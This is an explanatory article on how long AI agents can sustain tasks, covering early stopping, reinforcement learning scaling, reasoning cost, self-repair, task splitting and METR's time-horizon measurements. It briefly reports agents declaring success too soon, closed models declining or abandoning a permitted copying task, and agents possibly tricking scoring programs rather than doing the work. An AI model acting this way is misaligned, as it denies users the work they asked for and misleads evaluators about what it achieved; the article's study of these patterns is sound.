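| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.28 |

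The last column multiplies each percentage by the number of rules. By that measure, the agent found the same amount each time from two rules to five, and the percentage fell only because there was more to find. Even with a single rule, it scored only about a third of the available points. These results suggest that Luo and colleagues are wrong to interpret the falling percentages as a sign that agents struggle with length more than with individual rules.

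It is unclear why the model was no more likely to find a rule when there were more to find. It made about 88 tool calls with five rules and 46 with one, so it worked longer without learning more. It may have failed to plan useful experiments, or it may have stuck to its first guess (in-context locking). Either way, this experiment is weak evidence that endurance is the problem.

### Early stopping

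Agents can also give up or declare success too soon. In another of Luo and colleagues' games, agents entered pairs of letter sequences and had to infer five rules from the results. When they had to run 50 experiments before answering, the five models made between 54 and 99 tool calls on average. When they could answer at any time, they all stopped after 18 to 25 calls, and Qwen3-235B's score dropped by more than six points out of 100. Luo and colleagues report that people scored much higher than the agents on the benchmark's tasks.

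Stopping early doesn't always cause the failure. In a genetics game, DeepSeek-V3 made 12 tool calls instead of 71 when it was allowed to stop early, and did slightly better. Requiring more work didn't reliably help. As the step limit rose, GLM-4.5's score in the grid game peaked at 125 steps and then fell, while its score in the genetics game was highest at the lowest limit, 25 steps. An agent that isn't learning from its experiments may lose little by stopping early.

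Khanal and colleagues found a similar pattern on practical tasks. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. They take this as a sign that errors build on one another, but such early failures leave little time for that to happen. Harder first subtasks or a tendency to give up on long tasks would explain the increase at least as well.

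Early stopping can also distort a study's results. Willette and colleagues excluded closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, because in trial runs these models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. The study therefore can't show whether those models would have lost their place, though refusing to copy out thousands of lines by hand may be sensible for a model that could write a program to do it.

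### What is out of date

Most of these results come from models that have since been surpassed. Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and Luo and colleagues tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models in HORIZON and in Sinha and colleagues' experiments were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4. "Beyond pass@1" tested only open-weight models, some of them released in 2024. Of these studies, "Staying on Task", from September 2026, tested the most recent models, but with their reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

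None of these six studies includes the leading closed models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so we can't use their figures to judge how often today's best agents lose context or repeat their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about the models of the time, which further training could change. Leading models now finish tasks that take an expert about a work week, and they could hardly do so if their accuracy still fell as quickly as it did when models kept running totals in 2025.

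## What has made recent models last longer on a task

At least five things have helped: reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning, checking and repair, better management of context, and splitting work among many agents. Their effects are hard to separate because developers adopted several within a few months of one another and some work only in combination.

### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

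Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: METR's time horizon, a general index of capabilities, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the coding test WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead.

Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these scores best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. (For time horizon, the lines describe its logarithm, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.)

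A single straight line best fitted the scores on WeirdML V2 over time, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. The test also leaves little room for a long series of actions and corrections, so it may not reward endurance. But the researchers had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of pace.

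Written reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived together, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most. The three measures on which progress sped up also consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where programs can check the results.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning for language models usually compares the scores of several attempts at the same task. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

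This makes long tasks hard to learn from. Suppose a model gets 80% of steps right and makes 16 attempts at each task. On a five-step task, about a third of attempts succeed, so almost every group of 16 contains both successes and failures. On a 30-step task, about one attempt in 800 succeeds, and 98% of groups contain no successes. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports an extreme case in which about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when the model received a single reward at the end. With credit for partial progress, about 95% were usable.

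Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of task length on training in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. They built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions an agent needed to finish. Increasing the length alone made training unstable. Agents rarely found a successful sequence of actions by chance, and when they did, the algorithm had trouble identifying which actions had contributed to the success.

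Kim and colleagues let agents use larger actions that bundled several steps, and they divided the goal into subgoals. Both changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on versions of the tasks longer than those they had practised, which the researchers call *horizon generalization*. If this carries over to leading models, developers can build models that work on a task for a week without training them on many week-long tasks.

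Skill learned on short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly by imitating correct examples. It then solved 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step ones. On the eight-step tasks, it chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time, even when the researchers supplied a correct history. At that rate, it would get four such steps in a row right about 22% of the time, which nearly accounts for the result. The model failed mainly because it had never learned the later steps, not because its performance declined as the task went on. Training on the longer tasks changed the result.

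A common compromise is to begin with short tasks and lengthen them. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of training, that learning a long task directly from a single final reward takes exponentially more attempts than working up to it. *Long-MDR* (2026) applies the idea to research agents, starting with a low limit on tool calls and raising it to 75 turns. Early in training, a higher limit mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. The best limit also depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on tasks involving several apps but destabilised training on another test of tool use.

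### New abilities or better choices

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They investigate this by comparing Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with Pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts. If training raises Pass@1 but not Pass@1024, the model has probably become better at choosing among solutions it could already produce.

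Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model, each with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases Pass@1 rose while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. Some tasks on which the original model almost never succeeded were exceptions. On one such task, a planning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

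They also compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used on that question. This is only weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a shift in preferences can account for both the gains and the losses, even if training adds no strategies.

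Training could help a model last longer on a task just by changing which of its existing methods it prefers. Suppose a model knows two ways to do each step, one that works 99.9% of the time and one that works 90% of the time, and uses each half the time. It has an even chance of finishing about 13 steps. If training makes it always use the better method, that rises to about 693 steps, even though the model has learned no new method.

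### How returns to reinforcement learning are measured

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the resulting pass rate and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. On a logarithmic axis of compute, the curve is S-shaped.

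Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches 40%, halfway between them, after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It solves 56% of problems after 100,000 hours and just under 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase in GPU-hours adds 16 percentage points and the second adds only three.

Pretraining also has a limit, the floor on loss. The pretraining law predicts an error averaged over all kinds of text, and it includes model size and the amount of data. Khatri and colleagues' law instead predicts success on one kind of problem, for one model and one set of training problems, so a developer who changes the model or the training problems has to fit the law again.

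Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run on a model with 8 billion parameters and accurately predicted its pass rate at 100,000 hours, though this was only a twofold extrapolation. Cheng and colleagues found that such curves predict later training well for some mixtures of training problems and some subjects, but not for others.

The ceiling, A, bears most directly on whether reinforcement learning counts as scale alone. Many changes to the training recipe affected only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some moved the ceiling. Using more precise numbers for the arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of compute would have taken the old recipe past 0.52. Model size matters too. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated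 since, a much larger model in the same experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

People who see reinforcement learning as scale can point to a fixed recipe that improves predictably with compute and works better on bigger models. Those who see it as a new method can reply that researchers had to find the recipe and somebody has to supply tasks with reliable scores. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second fits the strict definition of "scale alone" better.

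### Longer reasoning and its price

A Transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it writes something down. Written reasoning removes that limit, which is why reasoning models could keep running totals for hundreds or thousands of steps, while models that answered directly failed after a handful.

Longer reasoning helps only if the model can use it. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. Reinforcement learning gave a modest boost at the same length of reasoning, and a much larger one by enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

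Ord then estimated the returns to each kind of compute from OpenAI's charts of its o1 and o3 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Giving o1 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

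By combining these slopes with older estimates for pretraining, Ord made what he calls an educated guess at the cost of a jump like those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

| Where the extra compute goes | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase needed to match one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning while the model runs | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
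| Pretraining | not estimated | 100-fold |

These rates describe the middle part of a curve, because each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to a score that can't exceed 100%. In Kaplan and colleagues' pretraining law, the same increase cuts the loss by a fixed proportion.

Reinforcement learning was nonetheless cheap to scale up at first, because developers had spent so little on it. If a company spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once it spends equal amounts on both, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over, and that further progress of this kind would come mostly from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run a model.

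Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely through longer outputs but disputes how bad the returns are. The slopes were estimated from a few points on charts with most of their numbers removed, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was cheap. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though it was tested with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. The cost of long reasoning also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the total price.

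A deeper problem is that exchange rates apply only to tasks the model can already do some of the time. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has made models able to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. Ord's forecast also assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's published losses have fallen much faster since February 2026.

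Longer reasoning has its own limits. *R-Horizon* joined problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier ones. Even the most advanced reasoning models it tested did much worse on the chains and divided their thinking badly among the problems.

Longer reasoning is the easiest of the five causes to count as scale, because it means running the same model for longer. The objection is that developers had to train models to benefit from it. Ord distinguishes between giving a model more time and making it more intelligent. That distinction matters less to someone who only needs a correct result, such as a shopkeeper balancing the year's books.

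### Checking and repairing

An agent that reliably catches and fixes its mistakes can, in principle, work indefinitely, because its effective error rate approaches zero as the share of errors it fixes approaches one. But models are poor judges of their own work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without information from outside the model about what is wrong.

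Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), describes a loop in which an agent writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats. If the agent makes a bad decision, a test will probably expose the consequences, so few mistakes are fatal.

In one post's experiment, agents worked on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, from instructions that took an hour or two to write, plus occasional reminders to keep going. The code was low quality. On an AI research task where progress depended on finding good ideas, agents in a similar setup did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of work. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that how long an agent lasts depends heavily on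 whether it can check its own work.

When work is easy to check, it can be scored during training, and the agent can find and fix its own mistakes during the task. Redwood Research suggests that checking during the task matters more. It sees agents performing much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their trainers can check. It sees a much smaller gap between tasks only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

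Persistence is partly learned, and a model can learn too much of it. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained on examples of different lengths. Those trained on longer examples persisted more when they had to recover from errors, but did worse on some easy tasks. On one text-editing task, a model trained on shorter examples succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, with about 13 rounds of action per attempt. A model trained on examples up to twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23 rounds. On another task, the model trained on longer examples often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem. Eight attempts per task are very few, but the failures show how persistence can do harm.

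An agent that repairs its own errors is using scale, because each round of testing takes more compute. But the extra rounds help only because the tests provide information the model lacks, such as the contents of a bank statement, which more compute can't supply.

### Managing context and memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish task length, context length and memory, which people often confuse. Task length is the number of actions a task needs, context length is how much text a model can read at once, and memory is whether information from an earlier step is still available later. An agent with a short context can finish a very long task if its scaffold keeps good summaries. Even a model with an enormous context retains nothing from an earlier session unless software saved it.

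One way to save space is to discard text selectively. The search agent in *LexiHorizon* (2026) keeps a complete record of its reasoning and actions but only the most recent tool results in full. Old search results take up a lot of room and can distract the model, while its earlier decisions are short and worth keeping. A bookkeeping agent could likewise keep every entry and the reason for it without rereading the invoices. *LexiHorizon* also applies this rule during training, so the model learns to work with a partly erased history.

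The evidence that memory software helps models complete longer tasks is mixed. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, but the memory scaffolds in "Beyond pass@1" did not help. Task size may partly explain this. Redwood Research considers scaffolds quite important once a task would fill about a third or more of the model's context, and most test tasks are smaller than that.

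Developers can improve scaffolds without adding compute, data or parameters, so better scaffolds are not a form of scale. Those who think scale will be enough can still argue that scaffolds only compensate for temporary weaknesses. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, for instance, long text hardly affected the largest models if it contained no mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider measuring how much credit models and scaffolds each deserve an unsolved problem.

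### Splitting the work

Splitting a task among agents gives each one a shorter job and a cleaner history. Meyerson and colleagues took this furthest in their million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi. Models tend to get worse as the puzzle grows when they solve it in a single long attempt, but when each request covered only one move, the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks. Voting worked so well because the errors were also close to random. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both.

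Splitting the task into small pieces also kept the cost down. By their formula, with one error per thousand moves, letting each vote cover 1,000 moves would raise the cost less than threefold, but letting each vote cover 10,000 would raise it more than 10,000-fold. Reasoning models had no advantage that justified their price.

Meyerson and colleagues present splitting as an alternative to building more intelligent models, but their system replaced a larger model with many requests to a small one, at least three for each of more than a million moves. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the position of the disks contains everything needed to choose the next move. *LEAD* (2026), which applies the same one-step method to the Towers of Hanoi and another puzzle, points out that discarding the history prevents earlier text from causing new errors. In a company's accounts, however,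 the history might contain the only explanation of a strange balance.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that real work becomes easier to split as it gets longer. Nobody could sensibly divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work is a little easier to divide. A month-long project benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

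If that were entirely true, endurance would stop being the limit once agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, or about two weeks of work. Agents could then make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work, others carrying it out, and written records replacing a shared understanding of the whole.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that no list of assignments captures. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that sense might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can work at length on tedious tasks, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and the approach may work for a surprisingly large class of software.

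Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* takes the opposite view, that projects don't decompose into tasks at all. Much of the necessary skill is spread through the working day and never appears on a task list, so an agent could master every listed task and still fail at the project. The disagreement is partly about how much of the work consists of dividing it up, coordinating the parts and noticing when the plan is wrong, which may be very little when keeping a shop's books but most of the job when developing a new product.

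Long mathematical proofs should be unusually easy to split among agents. Mathematicians already divide them into smaller results with exact statements, so one agent can prove a result without knowing how another proved the one before it. In a *formal* proof, written in a language that a computer can check, the checking software also rejects any faulty step before other agents build on it.

Running many copies of a model is simply scale, because it uses more computing power to run the same system, but dividing the work among them is organisation. If 10,000 copies proved a theorem by each taking a different part, researchers would need to let another 10,000 each attempt the whole proof separately to find out how much of the success came from their number.

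## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

Most of the evidence that agents can now finish longer tasks comes from METR's time horizons, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. METR calculates them by fitting a curve to human experts' completion times and the results of about a thousand runs of each model.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. If too few people succeed, it uses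 an expert's estimate instead.

Agents then try the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, and a program marks each run as a success or failure. Staff review any run in which the agent may have tricked the program instead of doing the work. They also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish.

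For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and α and β are constants fitted to that model's results. Every doubling of the human time multiplies the odds by e^(−β), so a higher β means the odds fall faster as tasks get longer. Some of METR's tasks are close variants of one another, so the fit gives less weight to each task in a large family.

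At 50% the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, with a logarithm of about 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). For an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
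| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

A model can therefore sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. This model fails half the time on two-hour tasks but still succeeds nearly a quarter of the time on eight-hour tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### What the number means

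AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR put at 4 hours and 50 minutes in late 2025. This figure measures how hard the tasks are, based on how long they take people, not how long the model can work unattended. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

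A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, which can't be divided as easily.

METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do an experienced employee's daily work, even in programming.

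An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when it put the model's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This difference matters for judging whether agents lack endurance or particular skills.

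### The record since 2019

The table shows METR's 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals where available. The first three were measured on the original tasks and the rest on the tasks METR adopted in January 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
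| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

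In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that exponential growth fitted the data better than linear or hyperbolic growth. METR hasn't tried to estimate where growth will level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because a curve that levels off looks almost exponential at first.

In January 2026, METR revised its collection of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new software for running the tests. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, and the results differed little.

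The new tasks changed the estimated pace:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| From 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised tasks made growth look faster because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days, just below the old estimate of 165.

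The starting year matters even more. Growth since 2024 looks much faster than growth since 2019 on either set of tasks, but the shorter trend is based on only a few models.

By spring 2026 the revised tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models either. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

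*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks, including some open-ended ones that require judgement. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, or about tenfold growth a year. This doubling time is within the January interval for models from 2023 onwards, so it doesn't by itself show that growth has sped up again.

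### Weak points in the measurement

The longest tasks matter most for today's models, and METR has the least information about them. Its January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others take. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours. According to METR (2026), about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly affect the results. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

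The dataset had only 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, so small changes in the analysis can move the figures for the best models by hours. In February 2026, METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in early March, and two days later Cotra gave the estimate as about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least some of the time, and four reliably.

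The human times also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating those times as exact. If METR's times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. METR, however, thinks its times are probably too high, because the people it hires lack the background an employee would have.

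Neither kind of error affects the growth rate much. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the horizons still double just as often. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

An error that grows with task length would matter more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would look too short, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

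The tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and a program must be able to score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It saw similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

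People who cite the chart often drop these qualifications. Many posts that share it imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to that implication. METR's own explanation of its method doesn't support that conclusion, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

If Cotra is right that many very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, their length is a poor measure of their difficulty. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure such projects by the calendar time a large team would need. Such a team could finish a hundred separate small jobs quickly, but it could not speed up a chain of discoveries in which each depended on the last.

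### Why equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then be as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and found that it fails in one part of the range.

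They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which could bend but never fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each model had its own α, but all shared β and f, so the fitted curve shows how the time a task takes humans converts into difficulty for AI in general. A second version gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and accounted for the tendency of repeated runs on the same task to agree.

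The difficulty curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A simplified example shows how this can make steady progress look like a leap. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of the time a task takes a human, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it doesn't rise. If a developer's models improve by one unit every four months, their horizon would take four months to go from one minute to two. The smallest further improvement would then take it past 30 minutes, and the next doubling, to an hour, would take another four months.

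To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families, fitted the curves on four fifths of them and predicted results on the rest. Both of their versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. All the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so this finding doesn't undermine the multi-hour horizons measured in 2025 and 2026.

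Extrapolation is riskier because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond the tasks they studied. If difficulty is nearly flat between 30 and 100 hours, a slightly better model could triple its measured horizon. If it rises steeply there, a large improvement might barely move the horizon. The same uncertainty applies to the longer tasks METR added the following month.

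They also plotted α, a model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, α matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore reflect growth in ability on these tasks more accurately than it reflects the length of task models can do.

### Whether capability has a natural unit

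A bigger objection is that even a perfect measurement of task length wouldn't show how much more capable a model had become. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that capability has no natural unit. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40, but someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. The scores probably rank the two people correctly, but they don't measure how much better one is than the other.

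Lewis compares time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's attempt to combine many tests into one number. On charts, the index rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons curve upwards. Lewis thinks they show essentially the same trend on different scales.

The index treats a model's score on a test as the result of a contest between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

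score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If a is 1, a model one unit below the test's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit many models' scores on many tests.

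Epoch AI uses the conventional logistic curve for σ, but other curves can fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently. The numbers are also arbitrary. GPT-5's score on the index went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

The two charts can agree. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on the index and have horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. The index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially, but each 10-point rise in the index matches a fourfold increase in the horizon, so either number can be calculated from the other. On a chart where each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by four, the horizons would also form a straight line.

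Lewis observes that a model's time horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of its total score on METR's tasks. A fixed increase in that score therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. On this view, the exponential growth comes from converting scores into human hours and is not by itself evidence that capability is accelerating.

### What this does to claims of a leap

How large the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks depends on whether growth is measured in hours or in doublings. The horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a larger gain in hours than all previous progress combined. But this was only a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

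The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may also have been smaller than it looked. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, which is METR's estimate for Opus 4.5. The intervals are a good reason not to treat the size of the gap as exact. But they overstate the doubt about which model is better, because they mostly reflect uncertainty over which tasks METR chose, and both models faced largely the same ones.

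Claims about acceleration also depend on how the benchmark is scaled. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores. If points at the top of that scale are easier to gain than points lower down, scores could rise faster while capability improved at a constant rate.

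The Epoch index and time horizons both sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. Lewis doesn't think this means they confirm each other, because researchers design and choose tests that can separate the models of the day, which could distort both measures in the same way. METR's January revision shows that the choice of tasks can matter, since it shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days without any change in the models.

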